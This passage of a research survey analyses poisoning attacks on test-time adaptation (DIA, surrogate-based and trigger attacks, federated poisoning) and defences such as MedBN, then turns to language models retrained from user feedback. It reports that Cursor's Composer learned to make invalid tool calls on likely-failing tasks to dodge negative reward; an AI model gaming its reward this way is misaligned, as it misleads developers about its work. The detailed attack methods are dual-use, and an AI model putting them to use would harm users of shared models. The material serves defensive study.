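Other methods keep a running average. Suppose the system combines 80% of the old statistics with 20% of the new batch's. The poisoned batch above then moves the mean from 0 to 0.1 and the variance from 1 to 1.94, so a benign activation of 1 becomes about 0.65, a much milder distortion. But the next batch starts from the altered values, even if it contains no malicious images. If the later batches are clean, the error in the mean falls to 0.08, then 0.064, and is about 0.01 after ten of them. The shifts in the mean over the poisoned batch and all later ones add up to 0.5, the same shift that TeBN would have applied to one batch. Spreading the shift over many batches usually helps, since small shifts may never change a prediction, but it also exposes people who never shared a batch with the attacker.

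DUA (dynamic unsupervised adaptation), which Mirza, Micorek and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Norm Must Go On*, keeps a running average whose new inputs count for less and less. It changes only the normalisation statistics and needs no gradients, which makes it fast. For the mean, the rule is

$$\hat\mu_k=(1-\alpha_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+\alpha_k\,\mu_k,\qquad \alpha_k=0.1\times0.94^k+0.005$$

where $\hat\mu_0$ is the training mean, $\mu_k$ is the mean for the $k$-th input, and the numbers are the published settings. The variance follows the same rule. The system adapts quickly at first and then settles, while the floor of 0.005 lets it go on following slow changes.

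This schedule makes the timing of an attack important.

| | First input | Fiftieth input |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on arrival | 0.099 | 0.0095 |
| Weight remaining after input 50 | 0.018 | 0.0095 |
| Further inputs until half its effect is gone | 9 | about 124 |

Early poison does more damage but fades faster at first. When the fiftieth input arrives, the first still has almost twice its influence, and that ratio never changes because every later update shrinks both contributions by the same factor. An attacker who supplies the first ten inputs moves the running mean 55% of the way to the attacker's value, while ten inputs after the fiftieth move it only 8% of the way. An operator who returns the system to its training statistics after a suspected attack removes the poison, but also restarts the schedule at the point where each input moves the statistics most.

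An attacker who supplies one input in ten for long enough keeps the mean, on average, about a tenth of the way towards their own value, even without controlling the early inputs. *Unsupervised BatchNorm Adaptation (UBNA)* (2022) describes a similar rule with a decaying weight for networks that label every part of an image. The rule was designed to improve adaptation, and its resistance to poisoned inputs that arrive late is a side effect.

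Wu and colleagues exclude methods that adapt to one image at a time, reasoning that these methods predict each image independently. They list DUA as one of these, but its running average makes each prediction depend on all the inputs before it. Cong and colleagues included DUA in their poisoning tests.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues built the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) to find the images that do the most harm to others in the same batch. If $M$ is the set of malicious images and $B$ the benign ones, the attacker's problem is

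$$\min_{M}\;L_{\text{attack}}\big(\theta^*(M\cup B)\big)$$

where $\theta^*(M\cup B)$ is the model after it has adapted to the whole batch, and $L_{\text{attack}}$ is a loss that falls as the attacker gets closer to the goal. This is a problem on two levels. Adaptation is itself an optimisation, and its result changes whenever the attacker changes an image. A full solution has to work through the adaptation again for every small adjustment to $M$.

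The researchers avoided most of that work with an approximation. Adaptation methods usually make one small weight update per batch, so DIA treats the weights as fixed and recalculates only the normalisation statistics, which reduces the search to a single level. At each of 500 steps, DIA recomputes the statistics and moves each malicious pixel slightly in the direction that lowers the attack loss. The success rates were usually within one percentage point of those from the full two-level search, which took about ten times as long. The approximation also means that the attacker doesn't have to know which adaptation method the victim uses.

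By changing the loss, an attacker can pursue any of three aims:

- In a targeted attack, the model gives one chosen benign image a particular wrong label.
- An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on all the benign images in the batch.
- A stealthy targeted attack changes the label of the chosen image while keeping the other predictions correct.

All six methods tested recalculate the statistics from the batch, and TeBN does nothing else. TENT also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to make the model's predictions more confident. The other four (hard, soft, robust and conjugate pseudo-labelling) adjust $\gamma$ and $\beta$ using different kinds of pseudo-label. Each batch contained 200 images and counted as one attempt. There were 750 attempts on each CIFAR collection and 375 on ImageNet-C. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a randomly chosen benign image received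 the randomly chosen wrong label.

| Data set | Malicious images in 200 | Success against TeBN | Lowest success among the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 | 25.87% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 | 55.47% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 92.80% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 | 46.80% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 | 93.73% | 71.60% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 100% | 99.87% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 | 80.80% | 57.87% |
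| ImageNet-C | 10 | 99.47% | 92.80% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 | 100% | 100% |

With 5% malicious images, the attack succeeded over 92% of the time on ImageNet-C but only about a quarter of the time on CIFAR-10-C. The weight updates gave some protection, but little once the attacker had enough images. Raising the weight-update rate fivefold lowered the attack's success against TENT on ImageNet-C from 75.73% to 52.00% with 5 malicious images, but made no difference with 20.

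With 20 malicious images, the indiscriminate attack raised TeBN's error rate on ImageNet-C from 47.79% to 79.03%. In the stealthy version on CIFAR-10-C, 40 malicious images kept the success rate above 75% while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by only about 2%. In most of these tests, the attacker could use any valid image, including ones that a person would find odd. When Wu and colleagues limited the change to 8 of 255 brightness levels per pixel, which is nearly invisible, the attack still succeeded almost every time on ImageNet-C with 32 malicious images.

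DIA assumes that the attacker has white-box access and can read the benign images in the batch before submitting the malicious ones. The indiscriminate attack also uses the correct labels of those images. Wu and colleagues suggest that the attacker could be a malicious insider, and acknowledge that outsiders would find this information hard to get. Later work has challenged the assumption that an attacker would have it. The results are best read as a measure of how much harm a shared batch permits, since they don't measure how often an outsider would succeed.

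*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested a weaker attacker, who had only the model's original weights while the system went on adapting. Against TENT on CIFAR-10-C, with 40 malicious images in 200, this restriction reduced the targeted attack's success rate from 72.36% to 53.73%, so an outdated copy of the model was still useful to the attacker.

On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's error rate under the indiscriminate attack was 28.13% when a single batch was attacked after clean ones, and 35.70% when every batch was attacked. Damage building up in the weights can't explain all of this increase, because the error rate of TeBN, which carries nothing over between batches, also rose from 31.02% to 35.30%.

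### Mixing in the training statistics

An attacker at runtime can't alter statistics fixed during training. Wu and colleagues therefore tried using them as a prior, a starting estimate that the batch can only partly override:

$$\bar\mu=\tau\mu_s+(1-\tau)\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\tau\sigma_s^2+(1-\tau)\sigma_t^2$$

The subscript $s$ marks the training statistics and $t$ those of the test batch. With $\tau=0.6$, the poisoned batch in the worked example is normalised with mean 0.2 and variance 2.88, and a benign activation of 1 becomes 0.47 instead of 0.21. With $\tau=1$, neither the attack on the statistics nor the adaptation has any effect. On ImageNet-C, accuracy on corrupted images began to fall only when $\tau$ exceeded 0.6.

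The researchers also noticed that DIA mainly disturbs the statistics in a network's later layers, perhaps because the malicious images look fairly ordinary in their edges and colours and become unusual only in more abstract features. The researchers therefore kept the training statistics for the last few normalisation layers and let the earlier ones adapt. Doing this for eight layers, with $\tau=0.6$ and 20 malicious images, lowered the attack's success on a standard ImageNet-C model by about 40%. Doing it for 16 layers lowered accuracy by about 2%.

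Another option is to start from an adversarially trained model, which is one trained on images altered to cause mistakes. With 8 malicious images on ImageNet-C, such models cut DIA's success rate by about 80%, but with 32, DIA still succeeded more than 70% of the time. The effect on accuracy depends on the data. With adaptation, these models matched a standard one on ImageNet-C, did better on CIFAR-10-C and worse on CIFAR-100-C. On clean CIFAR-10 images without adaptation, four of them scored between 84.59% and 88.25%, compared with 94.78% for a standard model.

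Together, the two changes to the statistics reduced the attack's success on ImageNet-C by about 50% for a standard model and 40% for an adversarially trained one, with negligible loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues did not consider the problem solved, because an attacker could respond by sending more images.

Filtering out suspicious images has limits as a defence. Some adaptation methods skip images on which the model is uncertain, but Park and colleagues found that malicious images tend to produce confident predictions. When 20% of a batch was malicious, at least 15% of the images that passed the filters were malicious. Filtering may also happen too late to protect the normalisation statistics. ETA, one of the methods that Wu and colleagues attacked, selects reliable images for its weight updates but calculates the statistics from the whole batch. On CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images,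 DIA succeeded against ETA 89.87% of the time, more often than against TENT.

### Using the median

Park and colleagues proposed median batch normalisation (MedBN), which replaces the batch mean with the median. They proved that a single malicious value can move the mean any distance, while the median stays within the range of the benign values as long as fewer than half the values are malicious. An operator can add MedBN to existing adaptation methods without retraining the model.

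MedBN still measures spread with a mean:

$$\rho^2=\text{mean}\big\{(z-\eta)^2\big\}$$

where $\eta$ is the median. In the worked example, $\rho^2$ is about 5.9, slightly more than the ordinary variance, and a benign activation of 1 becomes about 0.38. The batch has almost the right centre, but its benign activations are squeezed together as much as before. Replacing the spread as well, with the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), would remove most of that distortion. Park and colleagues tested all three versions with TeBN under the targeted attack, with 40 malicious images per batch of 200 on the CIFAR collections and 20 on ImageNet-C.

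| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C: error without attack / attack success | CIFAR-100-C: error without attack / attack success | ImageNet-C: error without attack / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 14.92% / 83.91% | 40.08% / 91.78% | 66.62% / 97.78% |
| MedBN | 15.19% / 19.16% | 40.77% / 2.80% | 69.55% / 0.36% |
| Median centre and median absolute deviation | 18.40% / 2.93% | 46.13% / 0.13% | 85.08% / 0.27% |

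The error rates are higher than those Wu and colleagues reported, partly because these tests used the most severe level of corruption. MedBN lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on the CIFAR collections and by about three points on ImageNet-C. The fully median version is slightly safer but makes the model nearly useless on ImageNet-C.

MedBN works well even though it leaves the spread exposed, possibly because networks like these usually set negative activations to zero after normalising. Inflating the spread squeezes the benign activations towards the centre without changing their signs, but moving the centre can make positive activations negative. In the worked example, the mean-based version turns a benign activation of 0.3 into a negative number, which the network then sets to zero, while MedBN keeps it positive.

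On the same ImageNet-C test, the attack succeeded 32.18% of the time against Wu and colleagues' method of mixing in training statistics, compared with 0.36% against MedBN. It succeeded 11.02% of the time against a running average that gave the old statistics 80% weight, and adding MedBN to that average reduced the rate to 0.27%. Park and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel in street scenes. One malicious image in a batch of three changed the label of a chosen pixel in 69.17% of attempts with ordinary statistics and in none with MedBN.

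The median is guaranteed to stay within the benign range, but predictions can still be wrong. When 80 of 200 images were malicious, still well short of half, targeted attacks against MedBN on CIFAR-10-C succeeded 38.27% of the time. On the same dataset, the indiscriminate attack with 40 malicious images raised MedBN's error from 15.19% to 22.34%, a smaller increase than with ordinary statistics but still a large one for users.

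Park and colleagues tested MedBN against an attack adapted to it, which kept the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. Against TENT with MedBN, this attack succeeded 7.47% of the time and the ordinary attack 18.36%. Because the adapted attack did worse than the original, its result is weak evidence of how strong the defence is. The ordinary attack is the better test because it already recalculates the median-based statistics at every step. However, it relies on gradients, and a slight change to an activation doesn't affect the median unless that activation is the middle value. The gradient therefore gives little information about how to move the median, and an attacker who searches in another way might do better.

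*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) presents a different defence, SAFER, against an attacker who prepares images on a surrogate model. SAFER makes several altered copies of each image, for example by blurring it, and combines the model's predictions for them. It gives more weight to the kinds of alteration whose predictions agree with the others and drops the kind that agrees least. It calculates those weights over the whole batch, so one person's image can still influence how the system combines the predictions for someone else's.

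## Weight updates from unlabelled inputs

The Distribution Invading Attack acts mainly through the averages of a shared batch, so an operator can contain much of it by putting each customer's inputs in separate batches. Most test-time adaptation methods also train the model on the inputs they receive, and the changes to its weights remain after the batch. An attacker who steers that training can harm people whose images arrive in later batches.

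### Three ways to train without answers

A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. TENT trains on those probabilities alone. It measures their entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes and low when one class has nearly all of it:

$$H(p)=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$$

With two classes, an even split has an entropy of 0.693 and a 99% confident prediction has 0.056. TENT computes the average entropy $\bar H$ of each batch and adjusts the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of the normalisation layers to reduce it:

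$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta\frac{\partial\bar H}{\partial\gamma},\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta-\eta\frac{\partial\bar H}{\partial\beta}$$

The model assigns more probability to whichever class it already ranks highest, which helps if that class is usually correct. To save computation, TENT makes its predictions for each batch before these changes take effect, so they first affect the next batch.

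An image's effect on the weights depends on how confident the model is. With two classes, the entropy changes with the gap between the two scores at a rate of $p(1-p)\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$, where $p$ is the probability of either class. The rate is about 0.05 at 99% confidence and 0.22 at 80%, but zero at exactly 50%, where the two classes are tied. An attacker therefore wants images for which the model slightly favours a wrong class, so that TENT strengthens the mistake.

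RPL (robust pseudo-labelling) trains on pseudo-labels. If the leading class has probability $p$, the loss is

$$L=\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

where $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary training loss, $-\log p$, which pushes the class's score up in proportion to $1-p$. RPL's push is $p^q(1-p)$. With $q=0.8$, the value that Cong and colleagues used, a leading class with a probability of only 0.2 gets a push of 0.22 instead of 0.80, while at 0.9 the two are almost equal. Doubtful labels, which are the likeliest to be wrong, therefore count for less. An image that raises the entropy usually lowers $p$ as well, so the same poisoned images work against both TENT and RPL.

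TTT trains on its rotation task instead. In its network, a shared feature extractor feeds two branches, one that identifies the object and one that predicts the rotation. Each incoming image changes the extractor and the rotation branch, but not the object branch. A poisoned image has to cause rotation errors at all four angles. Training then changes the extractor to correct errors the attacker created, and the object branch receives features unlike those it was trained on.

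In all three methods, the weights after $t$ updates are the starting weights plus every step taken since:

$$\theta_t=\theta_0-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{t}g_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient from update $i$. A running average loses a fixed share of any old value at each update, but this sum keeps every term. Poison in the weights fades only if later inputs happen to push the other way. Many training programs also use momentum, which adds a share of the previous step to the next one. At the setting of 0.9 that Cong and colleagues used for TENT and RPL, a poisoned gradient acts again at 90% strength in the next update, then at 81%, and so on. If the system keeps its momentum between batches, the total effect is ten times that of the first step.

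### Poisoning a model the attacker can't see

In Cong and colleagues' study, the attacker knows which adaptation method the service uses but can't see the model's weights or answers, and doesn't know its design or when the poisoned images will reach it. The attacker searches for images that raise the adaptation loss on a surrogate model, then sends them to the real service, hoping they will raise the loss there too.

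The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For most attacks, the surrogate was VGG-11, a network of a different design, trained on ImageNet. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 images, either uncorrupted or with severe glass blur, fog or altered contrast. The attacker could change each pixel of a poisoned image by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, four times the nearly invisible limit of 8 that Wu and colleagues tested. Damage grew as the researchers raised the limit from 8 to 16 and then to 32.

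| Method | Target and test images | Poisoned inputs | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, glass blur | 100 images | 36.90 |
| DUA | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100, uncorrupted | 10 images | 34.37 |
| TENT | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 40 batches of 200 images | 15.20 |
| RPL | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, altered contrast | 40 batches of 200 images | 10.07 |

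The second row is the drop from 76.20% to 41.83% that Cong and colleagues give in their summary. Their introduction attributes it to TTT, but none of their TTT models started at 76.20%. That starting figure belongs to the unattacked ResNet-50 for CIFAR-100, and the drop appears in their results for DUA, which changes only the normalisation statistics. The poisoned images for DUA were also much simpler than the others. They were ordinary images with random noise added, prepared without a surrogate. The study's best-known figure so shows how quickly a running average moves when the first ten inputs are all bad, and is not evidence about training on unlabelled inputs.

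TTT did worst of the weight-updating methods. On the glass-blurred images, its accuracy was 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and 26.97% after 100. Cong and colleagues explain that TTT adjusts the whole feature extractor, while TENT and RPL adjust only the normalisation layers. TENT and RPL also lost less accuracy after 8,000 poisoned images, but comparing image counts exaggerates the difference. TTT updates after every image and the other two after every 200, so TTT had 100 updates and the others had 40.

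The losses on the rotation task show how well the poison transferred. TTT's loss was close to 0 for unpoisoned images and around 1.5 for poisoned ones. A model that gave each of the four angles equal probability would have a loss of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, so the real model did slightly worse on the poisoned images than it would have by guessing. Unpoisoned images with blur or fog also had higher losses than clean ones, so an operator who rejected every image with a high loss would reject many of the images that adaptation is meant to help with.

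### Honest traffic before, during and after the attack

Poisoning did less damage when poisoned and unpoisoned images arrived in random order. After 100 inputs, TTT scored 93.43% on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images if none of the inputs were poisoned, 88.50% if about half were, and 86.60% if about four fifths were.

Adapting to honest inputs first gave the model's weights only limited protection against later poisoning. Cong and colleagues let TTT adapt to 5,000 honest images with glass blur, which raised its accuracy on such images by 8.50 points. Then 100 poisoned images lowered that accuracy by 22.60 points.

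Later honest inputs repaired most of the damage. DUA, for example, recovered to about 66% on glass-blurred images after 500 honest inputs, whether the attacker had sent 50 poisoned images or 500. This is largely because DUA's update rule leaves at most about 8% of any old value after 500 further inputs. For methods that update weights, the update rule doesn't guarantee recovery, although Cong and colleagues found broadly the same trend in all four methods. They call recovery inevitable for their attacks and leave attacks that cause irreversible damage to future work.

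In these recovery tests, the unpoisoned images had the same kind of corruption as the images used to measure accuracy. In a separate test, adapting a model to one kind of corruption sometimes raised and sometimes lowered its accuracy on another. If a camera's model is poisoned in fog and then receives only clear-weather images, its accuracy in the next fog may therefore recover less.

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on a TTT model, using foggy images and 100 poisoned inputs. Three of them alter each image before the model learns from it: reducing the number of colour levels, randomly resizing and padding the image, and compressing it as a JPEG. None of these three prevented the loss of accuracy. The fourth, adversarial training, did prevent it, but the researchers still count it as ineffective because it lowered the model's accuracy even without an attack and made each pass over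 the training data take about 13 times as long.

### Whether the early attacks were realistic

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that the first studies overstated the danger because they assumed attackers were too powerful. In their view, a realistic attacker can know the original weights, since many services start from a published model, but not the current ones, which change on the company's server. They also assume that the attacker can't see other customers' images, sends poisoned inputs while honest people are using the service, and has a limit that every query counts towards.

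The Distribution Invading Attack breaks the first two conditions. Su and colleagues instead object that Cong and colleagues' attack poisons the model before honest use begins and relies on a surrogate that never changes. They are right about the surrogate, but their objection about timing applies to the main results and not to the tests with mixed traffic or with 5,000 honest images before the attack.

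Su and colleagues also assume a stronger attacker than Cong and colleagues do. Their attacker has the original weights and receives the model's answers, including the full list of probabilities, while Cong and colleagues' attacker has neither. In most of their tests, the attacker poisons half of all inputs. It can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is about 77 of 255 brightness levels and more than twice Cong and colleagues' limit. They point out that the noise is harder to notice because the images are already heavily corrupted, but the same change would stand out in a clear photograph.

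The attack has three parts. First, the attacker keeps the surrogate up to date. The surrogate starts as a copy of the original model, and each time the service answers a poisoned query, the attacker trains the surrogate to match the probabilities in the answer. The attacker can then test 40 successive versions of an image on the surrogate and send only the last one, so the service never receives a suspicious series of near-identical queries.

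Second, the attacker keeps the features that the network computes for poisoned images statistically similar to those of normal images. Without this restriction, the search tends to find images whose features are far from those of any normal image, and what the model learns from them has little effect on normal images. The attack therefore penalises differences between each poisoned image and its original in the means and covariances of their features (covariances describe how features vary together).

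Third, the attacker chooses between two kinds of wrong answer. The high-entropy version spreads the probability evenly over all the wrong classes, which produces large updates in methods such as TENT. The low-entropy version makes the model confident in one wrong class, so the image passes filters that skip uncertain inputs. This version assigns a different wrong class to each true class, because some adaptation methods give less weight to a class that appears too often.

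### What the benchmark found

Su and colleagues tested these attacks and several older ones on seven adaptation methods. The table shows the share of benign CIFAR-10-C images that each method misclassified when the attacker's batches were spread evenly through the traffic.

| Method | No attack | Cong and colleagues' attack, adapted | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
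| TENT | 19.72% | 33.78% | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| RPL | 21.00% | 22.36% | 51.99% | 72.40% |
| EATA | 18.03% | 23.37% | 45.20% | 29.73% |
| TTAC | 17.41% | 17.75% | 34.00% | 18.67% |
| SAR | 18.94% | 19.53% | 26.80% | 24.56% |
| CoTTA | 16.46% | 16.57% | 18.12% | 17.54% |
| ROID | 16.37% | 18.76% | 19.06% | 17.00% |

TENT and RPL learn from every image. EATA and SAR skip unreliable ones, and TTAC tries to match the features of new images to those of the training data. CoTTA learns from altered copies of each image and keeps a slowly changing average of its weights, while ROID continually mixes the original weights back in. CoTTA and ROID, which stay closest to their earlier weights, lost less than three percentage points of accuracy under any of these attacks.

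A frozen model, which didn't adapt, misclassified 43.81% of the same images. An operator deciding whether to allow updates should compare the poisoned system's error rate with that figure as well as with the unattacked system's. Poisoned TENT and RPL did worse than the frozen model, and EATA did slightly worse under the low-entropy attack. The other four methods were still more accurate under attack than the frozen model.

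On CIFAR-100-C, TENT's updates made the model worse even without an attack. Over a long run of changing corruptions, it misclassified 60.25% of images, compared with 46.23% for the frozen model. The high-entropy attack raised TENT's error to 92.08%. The frozen model's error was much higher on ImageNet-C, at 82.08%, so every method tested still did better than no adaptation under the same attack, including TENT at 78.03%.

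The ImageNet-C results also weaken the case for the most resistant methods. A standard technique for making misleading images, not specially designed for adapting models, raised CoTTA's error from 63.02% to 68.83% and ROID's from 53.42% to 59.89%. When the attacker concentrated the same number of poisoned inputs in a short period, error rose by almost ten points for CoTTA and more than nine for ROID. So the claim that adaptation is safer than earlier work suggested holds for some methods under some attacks. The newer attack did much more damage than the older one to TENT and RPL, the two methods attacked in both studies.

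### Attacks that respond to a trigger

Many attackers gain little from lowering a model's overall accuracy, and a service that suddenly labels everything wrongly will attract attention. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) presents an attack that changes the model's answer only for images containing a trigger, such as a small patch in each corner. The attacker can place the trigger in the physical world, for example as a sticker on an object that somebody else's camera photographs.

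The attacker has the original model but doesn't know the adaptation method. To prepare the poison, the attacker repeatedly divides a private collection of images into three groups, which represent the victims' inputs, the poisoned inputs and the other users' inputs. The search rewards poison that makes the triggered images receive the chosen label and penalises changes in the other users' predictions. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the steps. Adding their losses together reduced the attack's success from about 87% to 38%, so the researchers gave priority to the attack and let the second aim influence only part of each step.

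The attack success rate in this study is the share of triggered images that receive the attacker's chosen label. When the attacker controlled half of each batch and could change brightness by up to 16 of 255 levels, the rate ranged from 79.28% to 95.90% on CIFAR-10-C, depending on the trigger and on which of five adaptation methods the service used. On ImageNet-C it ranged from 88.48% to 96.99%. Without an attack, it was below 4% on both datasets. The overall mix of predicted labels stayed close to normal, so an operator who watched only for a sudden rise in one label would probably miss the attack.

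This resembles a backdoor, but the experiments don't show that a hidden rule remains in the weights. A rule that survived into later batches would be far more dangerous. Nguyen and Nguyen explain that the effect comes from changes to the batch's mean and variance, and they assume that the attacker's and victim's images are in the same batch. Processing each customer's images in separate batches should therefore prevent the attack.

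MedBN, which uses the median of a batch, lowered the attack's success rate only to between 71.85% and 84.44%. Park and colleagues had reported much better protection, but in their tests the attacker controlled less than half of the batch. At one half, the median can move outside the range of the honest inputs' values. Nguyen and Nguyen also prepared their images on a model with ordinary statistics, which avoided the difficulty of attacking through a median, since it gives little useful gradient. Because both conditions changed at once, it is unclear how much each contributed.

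Nguyen and Nguyen compare their method with FCA, an attack that Rifat and colleagues published in 2025. Neither attack needs other users' data, but Nguyen and Nguyen class both as grey-box, along with the attacks by Su and colleagues and by Cong and colleagues. An attacker who knew only how to submit an image would have less information than the attackers assumed in any of these studies.

### Poison that spreads between devices

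In federated learning, many devices train copies of one model and send their weight changes to a server, which averages them and returns a new shared model. Device owners don't have to upload their data. If each device also adapts to its own unlabelled inputs, a poisoned update on one device can reach all the others.

Iftee, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *FedPoisonTTP*, study this arrangement with an attacker who controls a single device. The server's rule is

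$$\theta^{t+1}=\theta^t+\eta\sum_i w_i\,\Delta\theta_i$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change from device $i$ and $w_i$ its share of the data in that round. With ten equal devices and $\eta=1$, a poisoned change enters the shared model at a tenth of its original size, but all ten devices then start from the altered weights. The attacker may not take part in every round, so honest updates have time to push back.

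Because updates are averaged, the attacker has to predict a model that also depends on everyone else's updates. In Iftee and colleagues' design, the attacker keeps the last few shared models, calculates how much they have been changing per round, and subtracts an estimate of the attacker's own part, which leaves an estimate of the honest contribution. The attacker adds a planned poisoned update to this estimate, tests the result, and corrects the estimate when the server sends out the real model. The poisoned images are made to match honest features, as in Su and colleagues' approach, but here the purpose is to make the harm carry over to devices with different data.

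Iftee and colleagues report substantial drops in performance across honest devices on corrupted image benchmarks. The attack keeps its updates within a normal size so that they look ordinary. A federated server has to send its current weights to every participant, so the attacker knows the shared starting point in each round. This removes one objection to the attack's realism, since a central service can keep its weights secret. However, someone who controls a device could skip the poisoned images and send false weight changes directly. An outsider who can only show images to somebody else's device is a weaker attacker, but that case is closer to runtime poisoning in the strict sense.

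### Making the update harder to steer

Su and colleagues added protections one after another to a model that minimises entropy on CIFAR-10-C. The figures are again the error rates on benign images.

| Protection | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07% | 73.86% |
| Skip uncertain images | 46.24% | 35.86% |
| The same, plus altered copies of each image | 24.01% | 20.05% |
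| The same, plus averaged weights | 20.22% | 19.76% |
| Random restoration of weights alone | 29.68% | 50.68% |

The first protection ignores any image whose entropy exceeds 5% of the maximum possible. With ten classes, the limit is about 0.12, while a high-entropy poisoned image that reaches its target has an entropy of about 2.2. The filter therefore halves the damage from that attack, but it does much less against images designed to make the model confidently wrong. Nguyen and Nguyen's images of this kind had even lower entropy than benign images.

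Altered copies gave the largest further improvement against the low-entropy attack. The model has to make consistent predictions for an image and altered copies of it, such as blurred or cropped versions. Poisonous patterns are often fragile, so these changes can weaken them. Koziak and Guo's SAFER also uses altered copies and relies on the same fragility.

With averaged weights, the system keeps a second copy of the model that moves only 0.1% of the way towards the current weights at each update. One bad update hardly affects this copy. But if an attacker holds the current weights in a bad position, the copy covers half the distance in about 700 updates, so averaging mainly delays the attack's effect. With random restoration, each weight has a 1% chance of returning to its original value at each update. By itself, that would reset about half the weights within 69 updates, undoing useful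 adaptation as well as an attacker's changes.

With the first three protections together, the error under either attack was almost the same as TENT's 19.72% without an attack. However, Su and colleagues did not report an attack designed to defeat the combination, and Nguyen and Nguyen found that a simple change to an attack can weaken this kind of defence. CoTTA, which averages its weights, reduced their attack's success rate to about 13%. When they blurred, cropped or flipped the poisoned images before sending them, the rate returned to about 41%, although they had not optimised the attack against averaging.

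### What a weaker attacker can still do

An operator can make the attacker's surrogate less accurate by returning less information. To measure how much the attack depends on following the service's answers, Su and colleagues prepared the same kinds of poison on the original model, without updates. EATA's error was at most 23.76%, compared with 45.20% when the attacker could follow the answers. TENT remained vulnerable, with an error of 63.00%. They did not test a service that returns only the name of the leading class, which would fall between these cases.

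The attacker's share of the traffic greatly affects error rates for the better-protected methods. The rates below are for the stronger of the two attacks on each method.

| Share of inputs that are poisoned | TENT | EATA | SAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39.20% | 22.20% | 19.90% |
| 20% | 62.19% | 28.29% | 21.30% |
| 50% | 73.86% | 45.20% | 26.80% |

With one input in ten poisoned, TENT's error almost doubled from its unattacked level of 20.72%, while SAR's rose by less than one percentage point. Su and colleagues describe their attacks as effective at every share they tested, which overstates the effect on SAR. The trigger attack also weakens as the attacker's share falls. Its average success rate was about 60% when Nguyen and Nguyen varied the share evenly between 10% and 50% from batch to batch, and about 38% when most batches were near 10%.

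Even in the 10% row, the attacker has the original weights, sees every probability and can make large changes to the images. The closest test without those advantages is one of Cong and colleagues' mixed-traffic experiments. The attacker had neither weights nor answers, kept to the limit of 32 brightness levels and supplied about a fifth of the inputs to a TENT model trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by 2.90 percentage points on uncorrupted images, 4.90 on images with fog, 6.60 with glass blur and 11.60 with altered contrast.

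## Language models that learn from their users

A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, but the developer may later train a new version on what users typed and how they rated the answers. The update rule $U$ then consists of logging, selection, training and release. This process takes hours or longer, and its result affects everyone who uses the new version.

### From a conversation to a new model

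*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such a chain at Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor. Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, by reinforcement learning. The software records how users respond to Composer's work and converts their responses into rewards. Engineers compute new weights from billions of tokens (words or pieces of words), test the new version and release it. A cycle takes about five hours. "Real-time" here means that Cursor replaces the model often; the weights do not change while somebody is using it.

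An attacker has less control at each successive step.

| Step | What an attacker controls | What a developer can filter out |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | The prompts and the number of accounts, but the answers only indirectly | Duplicate or automated accounts, if the developer recognises them |
| Rating | The vote, or behaviour that counts as one, such as keeping a suggested edit | Votes from accounts that rate unusually often |
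| Selection | How ordinary the conversation looks | Prompts that dictate the answer, near-identical conversations, known falsehoods |
| Training | Only the records that passed selection | Excess influence, by limiting how many records one account or topic supplies |
| Testing and release | Nothing directly | Versions that do worse on the test questions |

Filtering training data can have side effects, as Jackson and colleagues found, though they don't discuss malicious users. Composer calls tools to read files or run commands, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A developer who discards suspicious conversations runs a similar risk, because training can't correct bad answers it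 never includes.

### What Microsoft said about Tay

Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and took it offline within 24 hours because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's published statements don't establish that users taught Tay to be offensive, although people often cite it as an example of this.

Peter Lee, a research executive at Microsoft, apologised for the tweets in the company's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) quotes him as admitting "a critical oversight for this specific attack", although Microsoft had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. A spokesperson told eWeek (*Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*) that some users had coordinated "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". In these quotations, neither Lee nor the spokesperson says that users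 changed Tay's weights.

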